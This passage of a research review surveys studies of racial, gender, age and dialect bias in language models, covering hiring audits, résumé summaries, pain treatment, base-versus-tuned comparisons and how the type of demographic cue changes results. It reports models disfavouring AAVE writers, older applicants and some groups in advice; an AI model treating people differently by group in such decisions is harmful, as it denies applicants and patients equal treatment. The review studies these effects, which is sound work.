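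Webster also reports that gender bias was larger in jobs the models estimated to be mostly female, with a correlation of 0.49. This is some evidence that occupation matters, but it covers three jobs and relies on the models' own estimates of who does them.

### Scoring a summary instead of the résumé

Companies may have one model summarise applications before a recruiter or another model evaluates them. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined nearly a million such summaries from four models. They matched each invented résumé to real job postings and gave it eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job.

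The facts stayed much the same under different names, but the assessments varied more, mainly in a minority of cases where the wording changed a lot. For example, Llama described an applicant for a chief executive's job as having "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but listed staff management as part of the same applicant's experience under a Black man's name.

Nghiem and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate applicants from 1 to 10 based on the full résumé, the whole summary or the assessment sentence alone. With the full résumé, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others. With only the assessment sentence, GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between the groups, and Gemma's differences were negligible.

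This would count as a success in a conventional name audit. But scores for the same applicant became less consistent, as the table shows for summaries written by Gemma.

| Rating model | What it read | Average spread between the eight names | Applicants with a spread of 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Full résumé | 0.53 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Assessment sentence only | 0.74 points | 14.0% |
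| Gemma | Full résumé | 0.35 points | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Assessment sentence only | 0.71 points | 20.6% |

The change matters most near a cut-off. If k of an applicant's eight versions reach the minimum score, k(8 − k) of the 28 possible pairs of names receive different decisions. When four versions pass and four fail, that is 16 pairs, or 57%. With a minimum score of 6, the average share of pairs receiving different decisions, across all applicants, was 2.9% when Gemma read the full résumé and 10.2% when it read only the assessment.

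The consistent racial differences probably disappeared partly because 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name. The second model therefore usually received no name, so the name could affect the score only through the first model's wording of the summary.

Much of the remaining variation had little to do with names. Nghiem and colleagues generated the summaries again under the same name with a different random seed (a number that controls the random choices in generating text). Between 72% and 88% of the cases that changed a lot between names also changed a lot when only the seed was different, so most of these assessments were already unstable. This instability is unfair to an applicant who gets the worse version, but it isn't a bias for or against a group.

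### A medical task

Pain treatment is a useful comparison with hiring because doctors in the United States tend to undertreat pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether models do the same. Their larger study tested 17 models, some under several settings, on 50 cases written by a clinician and six they wrote themselves. In each case, they presented the patient as a man and as a woman from each of four racial groups, either stating the group or using a name, and compared the answers with those for a White man.

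None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. For the clinician's cases, all but one of 238 differences in rated pain were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. When Young and Matthews corrected only for the tests within each model, a few differences were significant, and these favoured Black patients.

This is good evidence that the models rated the patients' pain alike. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because yes-or-no decisions give less precise estimates. A smaller study of four models in the same paper couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The larger study included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured Black-associated names by less than 1 point in the fourteen-model hiring audit. That audit had 24,024 pairs per model. The larger study had 150 pairs for each comparison on the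 clinician's cases, so it could easily miss a gap as small as the one in hiring.

It is also harder to say which patient gets the better outcome. A job applicant nearly always wants the interview, but a larger dose of an opioid isn't always better treatment. In all 50 of the clinician's cases, the recommended answer was to offer the drug at the lower dose. If a model gave one group the higher dose more often, that group might be getting better pain relief or less careful treatment.

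Young and Matthews also point to the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, which covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction, while the choice between rating and ranking had effects about as large as those of the names. In the pain study, the choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White male patient received the higher opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

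## Whether safety fine-tuning causes the reversal

Gao and colleagues suspect that training against discrimination overcorrected an earlier preference for White and male names. Researchers can check this by comparing models before and after safety fine-tuning.

If safety fine-tuning causes the reversal, a base model (pretrained only) should favour White and male names, and its tuned version should favour Black and female ones. The race and gender gaps should also shift together, because training against discrimination normally covers both. Other groups protected by discrimination law, such as older workers, should presumably gain too.

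Researchers have compared base and tuned versions of about twenty models. Most of the base models lacked the preference that tuning is supposed to have overcorrected.

### An early case at Anthropic

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, found that one of the company's own tuned models favoured women and non-White people. The researchers used a language model to generate decisions that people might hand over to an AI, and a yes-or-no question about each. They discarded faulty questions and kept 70, on subjects from job offers and mortgages to parole, organ transplants and figure skating. In every case, a yes was meant to be good for the person.

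One version of each of the 70 questions stated the person's age, race and gender. With nine ages, five racial groups and three genders, this gave 9,450 prompts for Claude 2.0. The other version stated the age but signalled race and gender through a name, such as Jalen Washington.

Tamkin and colleagues used the probability p that the model gave to yes, as a share of yes and no together, rather than counting its answers. They converted p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is the average difference in log odds between that group and the baseline, a 60-year-old White man. The conversion matters when the baseline is already close to 100%, where a probability has little room to rise. If the baseline chance of a yes is 50%, a score of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a score of 0.15 to about 54%.

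When the prompt stated the person's group, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every non-White group over White people. It disfavoured people over 60. When names signalled the group instead, as in a name audit, the model favoured female names, but the racial effects were much smaller, and the one for Black names was no longer statistically significant.

The effects kept the same direction when Tamkin and colleagues rewrote the questions in six styles, although one rewrite implied that the user wanted a "clean-cut all-American type". Emotional language made the effects larger, and a formal bulleted list made them smaller.

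Anti-bias instructions worked much better here than they later did for Karvonen and Marks, whose prompts contained company text. Two of the best were a statement that discrimination is illegal and a request to decide as if the protected characteristics had been removed from the profile. Each cut the average score to about 0.15, and the model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

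Some of the questions were flawed. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses them but excludes five, including two in which a yes is bad for the person, one about blocking a telemarketer's calls and one about suspending someone's account. It also notes that human raters saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios. But five bad questions can't explain the result, because Claude favoured Black people over White people in nearly all of the scenarios when the prompt stated their race.

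Tamkin and colleagues offer two guesses about the cause. The people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the median American voter, or the model may have overgeneralised from training examples meant to counteract racism and sexism, and become more favourable to the groups in those examples. Both guesses attribute the reversal to post-training, but Tamkin and colleagues did not include a base version of Claude 2.0 in the study, so they could not test either.

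### The same name audit before and after tuning

Bone and colleagues seem to have published the only name audit of matched base and tuned models. They gave both versions of their ten open models, each from a different developer, the same choices between two applicants for a vacancy. The applicants came from 76 occupations that usually require a degree. Bone and colleagues changed one applicant's name and graduation year, using the name lists from the 2022 field experiment, and showed each pair in both orders, for a total of 121,600 prompts per version.

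The table gives the gaps in percentage points, rounded to whole points. "None" means the difference was not significant.

| Model | Race gap, base | Race gap, tuned | Gender gap, base | Gender gap, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 3 for Black names | none | 3 for female names | none |
| Falcon H1 | none | none | 6 for female names | 5 for female names |
| Gemma 3 | 7 for White names | none | 1 for female names | 4 for female names |
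| GLM 4 | 4 for Black names | 3 for Black names | none | none |
| Granite 4 | 6 for White names | 1 for Black names | none | 4 for female names |
| Ministral 3 | 1 for Black names | 1 for Black names | 2 for female names | 2 for female names |
| Moonlight | none | 5 for Black names | 1 for female names | 1 for female names |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 1 for Black names | none | 3 for female names | 10 for female names |
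| Olmo 3 | 2 for Black names | none | 3 for female names | 2 for female names |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1 for White names | 1 for Black names | none | 2 for female names |

Three of the ten base models favoured White names, while five favoured Black names. None favoured male names, and seven favoured female names. Most of the base models therefore had no bias towards White or male names for safety fine-tuning to overcorrect.

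Tuning moved four models towards Black names and four away from them, and left two unchanged to the nearest point. Two models, Granite 4 and Qwen 3.5, did reverse on race as the hypothesis predicts, and Gemma 3 went from a strong preference for White names to none.

Racial and gender preferences did not clearly shift together. The correlation between the two shifts is about 0.4, calculated from rounded figures, and with only ten models that could easily be chance. Tuning moved Nemotron about 7 points towards female names but not towards Black names, while it moved Moonlight towards Black names but not towards female ones.

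The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the two models behind the average shift towards Black names, assessed applicants poorly. How well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy had almost no effect on their assessments, but a large effect on those of the tuned versions. In Granite's base version, the penalty for Black names was about 12 points among younger women and only 2 among younger men, which could reflect a reaction to particular names rather than a general preference for White applicants.

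The most consistent effect of tuning was on age. Eight of the ten models shifted against applicants over 40, and the average shift was 3.6 points. US law protects these workers from discrimination too, so training that overcorrected for discrimination should have helped them. The overcorrection hypothesis could still hold if safety training covers race and gender much more thoroughly than age, but that is an extra assumption.

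### Larger effects that come with better judgement

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) make the strongest claim that tuning causes these preferences. They compared ten matched pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants, across 177 occupations. The résumés had no names, but a block of personal information stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status.

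The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black applicants, and tuning increased that lean without reversing it. Converted to probabilities, the published coefficients imply that a base model would choose a woman over an equally qualified man 50.6% of the time, and a tuned model 53.2%. For a Black applicant against a White one, the share rose from 50.5% to 52.4%. Wang and colleagues describe this as an amplification of about 400% for each group.

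Tuning also increased the weight the models gave to each qualification by 235% to 352%. The base models had chosen almost at random. A model that becomes more responsive to everything in a résumé will also respond more to a stated gender, whether or not its training covered discrimination.

One way to separate these effects is to divide the weight on each trait by the weight on a year of work experience. The results, in months of experience, are:

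| Stated trait | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 3.3 months' advantage | 3.8 months' advantage |
| Black | 2.4 months' advantage | 2.9 months' advantage |
| Disabled | 4.4 months' disadvantage | 2.6 months' disadvantage |

By this measure, the advantages grew by about a fifth, not fivefold. Measured against other qualifications, they grew by between 10% and just over 50%. Wang and colleagues say tuning worsened the penalty for disability by 152%, but the penalty shrinks whichever qualification we use.

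The larger figures still matter to applicants, because a tuned model is more likely to choose the woman when two candidates are equally good. But most of the increase may come from the model choosing more decisively.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes all of it. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million examples in the model's first tuning stage concern safety. Of these, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples that argue for a group's equality are 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This might explain why disabled applicants fared worse than the other two groups, though the comparison covers only three groups in one model's data.

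The safety examples that mention gender make up only about 0.3% of that stage's data. A small set of examples can still have a large effect on a model, but nobody has yet measured the effect of these by training a model without them.

### One model at each stage of training

OLMo 3 is also useful because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases a copy of the model after each stage of training. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers. It then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check.

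Bone and colleagues ran their audit on all four copies of the 32-billion-parameter version. The base model favoured Black names by 2.0 points. This preference disappeared after supervised fine-tuning and did not return. The preference for female names stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 points in all four copies. The penalty for applicants over 40 rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points in the first tuning stage. So in the model with the best-documented training, tuning removed a preference for Black names rather than creating one.

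The result for gender was different in a story-writing task. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter version to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the workers' gender. They then used another model to classify the main character as male or female.

The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first tuning stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half of the base model's characters had been women, about 76% would have been women after the third stage. In nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15, women already made up a larger share of the base model's characters than of US workers.

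Imitation of the tuning data doesn't explain the shift. Female nouns and pronouns outnumbered male ones in that data by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men.

The jump after the first stage is hard to interpret, because the base model got the opening of a story to continue and the tuned versions got an instruction. The later increases don't have this problem. But the odds were still rising in the last stage, which is odd because that stage rewards checkable answers and has no obvious connection with discrimination.

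Tuning made the smaller OLMo model more likely to write stories in which a worker is a woman, but it did not make the larger one more likely to select a woman for an interview. The difference in model size may explain these results. The difference in task may also explain them, so auditors should be careful about using evidence from stories to explain hiring decisions.

### When tuning strengthens a bias against Black people

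Tuning can also push a model's racial associations in opposite directions, depending on how a prompt brings up race. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. Some prompts were explicit, asking whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" to guns, guilt or negative words, while others were implicit, asking it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

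| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Implicit: matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

An audit that asked direct questions would conclude that tuning had nearly removed the bias. One that used word matching would find that tuning had made it much worse. (The base model's 49.6% may reflect guessing as much as prejudice.)

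The result changed when Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake. The tuned model then matched the Black names with the negative words only 38.5% of the time, so it gave those words slightly more often to the White names. They suggest that the tuned model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, and that its safety training has an effect only when it represents the words as race. When they inserted the internal activations for an explicit mention of race into the ambiguous prompts of the smaller Llama 3 8B, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which fits this explanation.

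This is some of the better evidence for overcorrection, since a tuned model that recognised race leaned against the White names. But the paper's text doesn't give the base model's result with names, so we can't tell whether tuning reversed a preference. Matching words is also a very different task from choosing whom to interview.

Developers have described tuning as reducing bias. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested six OpenAI models on 66 kinds of chatbot task, comparing answers to users of different genders and races. They report that reinforcement learning after pretraining significantly reduced harmful stereotypes. The study measured how a chatbot treats its user, not how it judges a third person, so a model that does well on this measure could still favour applicants from some groups.

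Tuning also does not always leave a measurable preference. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), demographic cues had no significant effect on how GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol scored or ranked CVs. Changing the cue altered the shortlist about as much as running the same CVs again, or less. This variation between runs could hide a small bias, as the paper points out, but a large one would probably have shown up.

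### Other explanations

Changes in pretraining data may explain the reversal. Recent base models lean towards female names before any tuning, and half of those in the name audit lean towards Black names. Newer training text could contain different associations, and some of it was probably written by earlier tuned models, whose preferences a new model could then pick up. None of the matched comparisons includes a base model from the generation of GPT-3.5, so it is possible that base models of that generation favoured White and male names.

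Models may also be imitating the diversity language of large employers. But Claude 2.0 favoured the same groups in questions about visas, loans and security clearances, so hiring language can't be the whole explanation.

Model size is a less likely explanation. A base model and its tuned version are the same size, so size can't explain a difference between them. Wang and colleagues tested tuned models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and all the models favoured women.

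### Accident or intention

People who accept that post-training causes the preference still disagree about whether developers wanted it. One side thinks developers expected their models to absorb prejudice against women and minorities, trained against it with crude tools, and accidentally overcorrected. A preference for any group also creates a legal risk for employers who use the model, so companies have little apparent reason to want to sell a model that has one.

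People who attribute the reversal to safety fine-tuning point to developers' incentives. A developer would face a scandal if its model seemed to disfavour Black applicants, but much less criticism if the model slightly favoured them. A small lean towards Black applicants would therefore give the developer a safety margin, and some of its staff and critics may think the lean is fair.

A third possibility is that training a model to write like a polite, educated person also teaches it the social views common among people who write that way. This could cause the reversal without a mistake in safety training or any plan to produce it.

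Published evidence doesn't show whether the preference was intended, but Anthropic's 2023 paper shows that the company knew about it, disclosed it and offered instructions that reduced it. In it, Tamkin and colleagues declined to say how far anyone should correct discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups, because people disagree about affirmative action. They described their instructions as a way for others to choose the level of correction. Gao and colleagues take a firmer view, arguing that a hiring tool that favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

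An unintended preference could also persist because no one has a strong reason to remove it. This seems at least as plausible as a deliberate policy. To find out, we would need developers' internal test results and the instructions they gave raters.

### An experiment that could settle the cause

The comparison that *Biases in the Blind Spot* suggests requires two versions of a model whose training data differ only in the safety fine-tuning. Existing pairs don't meet this standard, because post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, judge qualifications and avoid offence all at once. OLMo 3 would allow a better experiment, since anyone can repeat its training with altered data.

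A researcher could start from one base model and train four versions:

- one with the full tuning data
- one in which neutral examples replace all of the safety examples
- one in which neutral examples replace only the safety examples about race and gender
- one with those examples rewritten so that they object equally to discrimination against any group, including White people and men

The preference data in the second stage would need the same edits, or the bias could return there. Each version would also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

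The researcher would then run the same name audit after every training stage, with one prompt format that even the base model can handle. The audit should cover occupations dominated by men and by women, and use both individual scoring and pairwise choice. It should also vary the candidates' qualifications, so that the researcher can express the effect of a name in months of experience and not mistake a more decisive model for a more biased one.

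The explanations predict different results. If overcorrection is the cause, the base model should favour White and male names, the full version should favour Black and female ones, and the two versions without examples about race and gender should not show the reversal. If raters' preferences are the cause, the shift should appear when the model learns from better and worse answers. If pretraining is the cause, all four versions should favour the same groups as the base model. If tuning only makes the model more decisive, the effects of names and qualifications should grow together, even without safety examples.

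Sample size would be a problem mainly for the base model. With 24,024 pairs, as in the fourteen-model audit, the margin of error is about 0.3 points for a model as consistent as GPT-3.5-turbo, but about 0.9 points for a base model that gives different answers in half of all pairs. The researcher would need roughly nine times as many pairs to measure the base model's starting preference as precisely.

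## What happens when the group is signalled by something other than a name

A name is one cue, meaning a feature of a prompt that signals a group. Other cues to a person's race or gender include their dialect, an explicit label and an earlier conversation. In several studies, models did not favour Black people under every cue, which suggests that they do not simply favour the group.

### Names and dialect in the same models

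*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which 19 models from nine organisations answered yes-or-no questions about people, including whether they were hireable. In one, the models read pairs of short biographies that differed only in the first name. In the other, they read pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

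All 19 models judged people with Black names more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. They all also judged the AAVE writers less hireable than the standard English writers, by 30.5 points on average. An audit of these models would therefore find a preference for Black applicants if it used names, but a much larger preference against them if it used dialect.

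The two experiments used different texts, and the dialect result for hiring comes from only 15 pairs, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. The models might also have marked down any informal writing, whoever wrote it, since they were 77 points less likely to call the AAVE texts professional in tone. Törnberg replies that AAVE is a complete linguistic variety, so nothing in the language itself justifies rating its speakers as less educated.

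An employer whose model screens out applicants who write in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) will reject more Black applicants, even if the model never represents anyone's race. But to find out whether the model responds to race, an auditor would also need to test it on informal texts that readers don't associate with Black Americans.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated AAVE tweets less favourably, and the bias grew when the prompt stated the writer's dialect. This is some evidence that the penalty is about more than style, and that models do not always become more careful when a prompt mentions a group openly.

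Even when names signalled race, the models Törnberg tested favoured Black people only on some questions. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias outsiders check most often, in hiring by name, and did little about other biases. The results fit this explanation, but Törnberg did not test it by comparing the models with their base versions.

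### Four kinds of cue in requests for advice

Young and Matthews tested both names and explicit race labels, partly because Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had found that the choice of cue can change the size and direction of the measured bias. They expected names to reveal a bias in pain treatment that labels would hide, because developers train models to respond carefully to stated race. They found no such bias with either cue.

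Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user in the United States asked whether to seek medical care, asked a legal question, or asked what salary to request. They signalled the user's race and gender in four ways:

- **Names:** first names from three published lists, each with 50 names for every combination of Black or White and male or female
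- **Dialect:** the same question translated into AAVE by a model, with every translated component checked by a native speaker
- **Earlier conversation:** a real exchange between a chatbot and someone who had reported their race and gender, taken from one of two datasets
- **Explicit label:** a short memory note stating, for example, that the user was a Black male

The ratio for each task, model and cue is the average outcome for Black users divided by the average for White users. A ratio of 1 is parity, and a ratio of 1.02 means Black users got a 2% higher salary or 2% more yes answers. The table shows the range of results for Black users across the cues.

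| Task | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.7% lower to 7.7% higher | 1.7% lower to 2.5% higher | 0.1% higher to 7.5% higher |
| Legal | 4.1% lower to 2.4% higher | 5.0% lower to no difference | 1.6% lower to 6.3% higher |
| Salary | 0.1% lower to 1.8% higher | 0.6% lower to 1.5% higher | 8.0% lower to 0.6% higher |

Randomness in the answers does not explain these ranges, at least for GPT-5.2. When Tonneau and colleagues repeated a sample of its prompts five times, its average answers varied only a fifth to an eighteenth as much between runs as between cues.

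In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama favoured Black-associated names by 3 points, but here it gave Black users less favourable legal advice than White users under most cues.

### How the reversals were counted

Tonneau and colleagues counted a reversal for a combination of task and model if at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. For example, a ratio of 1.02 for names (interval 1.01 to 1.03) and 0.98 for dialect (interval 0.97 to 0.99) would count as a reversal, but the same ratios with overlapping intervals would not.

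By this rule, the direction reversed in eight of the nine combinations for both race and gender. These counts don't necessarily mean that the results are almost completely unstable, because the rule is fairly easy to satisfy. Eight cues make 28 possible pairs, and only one has to meet the rule. The rule also doesn't require both cues to differ clearly from parity. For example, Llama's legal advice counts as a reversal, although its results run from a 5% disadvantage for Black users to almost exactly no difference.

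Only three of the nine combinations have a gap of about 1% or more in each direction for race, and only two do for gender. The three for race are Llama's medical advice and the legal advice of GPT-5.2 and OLMo 2. So some of the 16 reversals are real, but many are between a clear gap and a negligible one.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked how often an auditor using only one cue would reach a different conclusion from the majority of cues. This happened in 23 of 71 cases for race (32.4%) and 14 of 62 for gender (22.6%). They say the audit would get the direction wrong in these cases. But their test had three possible conclusions, one of which was parity, so some of the disagreements may be about whether a gap exists rather than which group it favours.

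Names rarely disagreed with the majority on race and never did on gender. Dialect disagreed in six of the nine race combinations, and conversations in five. This comparison may make names look more trustworthy than they are, because the three name lists supplied three of the seven or eight votes in each combination. If the lists agree with one another, one or two other cues are enough to complete a majority. Names would probably have disagreed more often if the three lists had counted as one vote.

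### Why a correlation of 0.99 can mislead

The three name lists seem to give almost identical results. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much adding a cue changed the answer to each question, and the changes produced by different name lists correlate at about 0.99. This agreement does not by itself show that a name audit measures racial bias reliably.

But the changes produced by Black names and by White names also correlate at about 0.99. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the effect of adding any name, which varies widely from question to question. The difference between the groups is small by comparison.

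An invented example shows the problem. The figures are changes in the probability of a yes, in percentage points.

| Question | White names | Black names, first list | Black names, second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I see a doctor about tremors? | up 30 | up 31 | up 29 |
| Should I see a doctor about bruising? | up 10 | up 11 | up 9 |
| Should I see a doctor about weight loss? | down 5 | down 4 | down 6 |

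All three columns correlate perfectly, yet the first list shows a 1-point advantage for Black names and the second shows a 1-point disadvantage. To check whether name lists measure the same bias, an auditor would have to subtract the White result from the Black result for each question, then compare those differences between lists.

The average correlation between different kinds of cue was only about 0.62. Telling a model that a user is Black doesn't have the same effect on its answers as giving the user a Black name, even before comparing Black users with White ones.

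### How seldom the models inferred race from a name

Tonneau and colleagues also gave the models the same prompts and asked them to infer whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often the models inferred that a user with a Black cue was Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
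| Names, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation, depending on the dataset | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.2 recognised names as Black about four times as often when they came from one list of Black names as when they came from another. The list with the highest recognition rate includes names such as Jamarcus and Lakendra, while the one with the lowest includes Byron, Jackson and Monique. Two auditors could therefore both say they used Black names but give the model very different amounts of information about race.

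Models can do much better when the task is only to classify a name. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports up to 84.7% accuracy on a sample of Florida and North Carolina voters with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. The models probably weren't just recalling published records, since *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that they still outperformed a standard statistical method on voter files that had never been posted publicly.

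The two tasks differ because the voter files include surnames, while Tonneau and colleagues used first names inside a longer request. Still, a model may be able to link a name to a race but not do so when it reads a question about tremors.

The race a model inferred predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had signalled. When GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black rather than White, it recommended a salary about $1,239 higher, after controlling for the question, the signalled race and the readability of the prompt. The signalled race was associated with a difference of only $238 in favour of Black users. In Llama's medical advice, the difference was 5.0 percentage points for inferred race and 0.4 for signalled race, again in favour of Black users. But inferred race made no detectable difference to GPT-5.2's medical and legal advice.

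Suppose the $1,239 is the effect of inferring that someone is Black. Ignoring White names that the model misidentifies as Black, a list whose names GPT-5.2 identifies as Black 35.6% of the time would then produce an average gap of about $441 from this effect, and a list with a rate of 8.6% would produce about $107. An auditor using the second list might find no significant gap and conclude that the model is less biased.

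This is only an illustration, because the $1,239 is a correlation and names signal more than race. The models also answered the question about race separately, so their answers don't show what they represented internally while giving advice.

### Effects that don't depend on recognising race

OLMo 2 never inferred that someone writing in AAVE was Black, but dialect still produced its largest racial gaps, so the wording itself seems to have changed the advice. For example, it recommended a salary 8% lower when a question was written in AAVE than when the same question was written in standard English.

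Signalling the group through a conversation changes the prompt even more than dialect does. Conversations raised the average prompt length from 42 words to between 182 and 288, and the reading level by about five school grades. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, but explained only a small part of the variation.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied what in a conversation affects a model's answers. They added questions about health, law, politics, government benefits and salaries to the end of each of about 34,500 real chatbot conversations, and had three models answer them. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and never by more than $883. Recommended salaries could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual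 conversations.

The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's group did. Someone who had been discussing a job search got a different salary recommendation from someone who had been discussing travel. Groups differ somewhat in what they talk about, so topic can produce a gap between them without the model inferring anyone's group. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, was also poor at guessing users' characteristics, and on ethnicity it did worse than always guessing the most common group.

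Conversation is a risky cue in small samples because, with only a few conversations per group, a single unusual topic could decide which group appears to be favoured. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 sets of conversations from each of two datasets. In one dataset, the conversations in each set began with the same question. In the other, they matched only the structure of the conversations, not the topic.

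### Six cues across seven models

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared cues across more models and tasks. They gave seven models 1,666 questions, including medical claims to check and personal disputes to judge, and collected about 10.5 million responses. Names and explicit labels appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the conversation. The other two cues were human-written conversations and model-generated ones.

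The cues correlate at 0.91 to 0.96, but as with the name lists, this mostly shows that the models gave similar answers to the same questions. The differences between groups varied much more. Weeber and colleagues tested for them in 24 combinations of task and characteristic (age, gender or race). The number of significant results depended on the cue:

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
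|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Conversation written by a person | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit label in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

With 24 tests, the single significant result for names could be a false alarm. An auditor who used names in the system prompt would have found almost no differences between groups, even though explicit labels would have shown them in nearly every test.

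On two tasks, changing the cue also reversed the direction of the difference between Black and White users. One task was judging disputes from a Reddit forum, measured by how often a model agreed with the forum's verdict. Agreement tended to be higher for Black users when the cue was conversations, but it was higher for White users when the cue was explicit labels. The other task was writing about political issues, measured by how negative the text was. Neither is a direct measure of which user got the better outcome, so these reversals are less relevant to hiring than a reversal in salaries would be.

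Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take an explicit label as a request for personalised advice, since people rarely mention their race before asking a question unless they think it matters. If so, a label changes what the user seems to be asking for, as well as signalling the group more strongly than a name does. However, Weeber and colleagues used only five names and five conversations per group and did not control the conversations' topics, so some of the differences between cues may come from the particular examples they chose.

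### How much the cue explains about hiring audits

The type of cue can explain why some name audits conflict with studies that used other cues, but not why most of the conflicting hiring audits disagree with each other, since those all used personal names. Wang and colleagues, for example, stated each applicant's race and gender in the résumé, so their results needn't match those of a name audit. Even with explicit labels, the favoured group can change. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who also used labels, found that inclusive language in a job advertisement favoured non-White candidates, while cultural-fit language had the opposite effect.

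The choice of names may explain some of the disagreement about the size of the gap. If a model recognises fewer of the names as Black, the gap should shrink towards zero, but this alone should not reverse it. A reversal would require the names to differ in something else the model responds to, such as the social class or age they suggest.

Like OpenAI's chatbot study, the advice studies measure how a model treats its user, not how it judges an applicant. A model might recommend a higher salary to a Black user without being more likely to select a Black applicant. The studies also mostly restricted answers to yes, no or a number, so they don't capture differences in tone or explanation that a real user would see.

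The dialect results are also limited because Tonneau and colleagues compared AAVE with standard English, which isn't specifically White in the way that a White-associated name is. They point out that a White regional dialect would also signal region or class, so there is no ideal counterpart. GPT-5.2 generally answered "unknown" when a prompt contained no cue, so its dialect comparison is between a Black cue and no racial cue.

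A real application can contain several of these cues at once. An applicant with a Black-associated name might write a cover letter with features of AAVE. Törnberg's results suggest that the name would help and the dialect would hurt, but the study tested them separately, and their combined effect could differ from the sum of the two.

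## What disagreement between audits shows about a stable disposition

Models can favour Black applicants when a name signals race and disfavour them when dialect does, and audits of GPT-3.5 reached opposite results on gender. A sceptic might conclude that name audits don't measure any lasting property of a model. The argument runs as follows:

1. A stable disposition keeps its direction across equivalent measurements.
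2. The published audits are equivalent measurements.
3. The audits disagree about direction.
4. So they do not measure a stable disposition.

The first premise is close to a definition, since a stable disposition is a tendency that keeps its direction across reasonable changes of wording, task and cue. The second premise is doubtful, but giving it up has a drawback.

### Disagreement that chance can produce

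Even the first premise needs a qualification, because every measurement contains some error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the social sciences' theory of measurement to algorithms, starting with the example of height. A measured callback gap is the true gap plus an error, just as a measured height is the person's true height plus an error.

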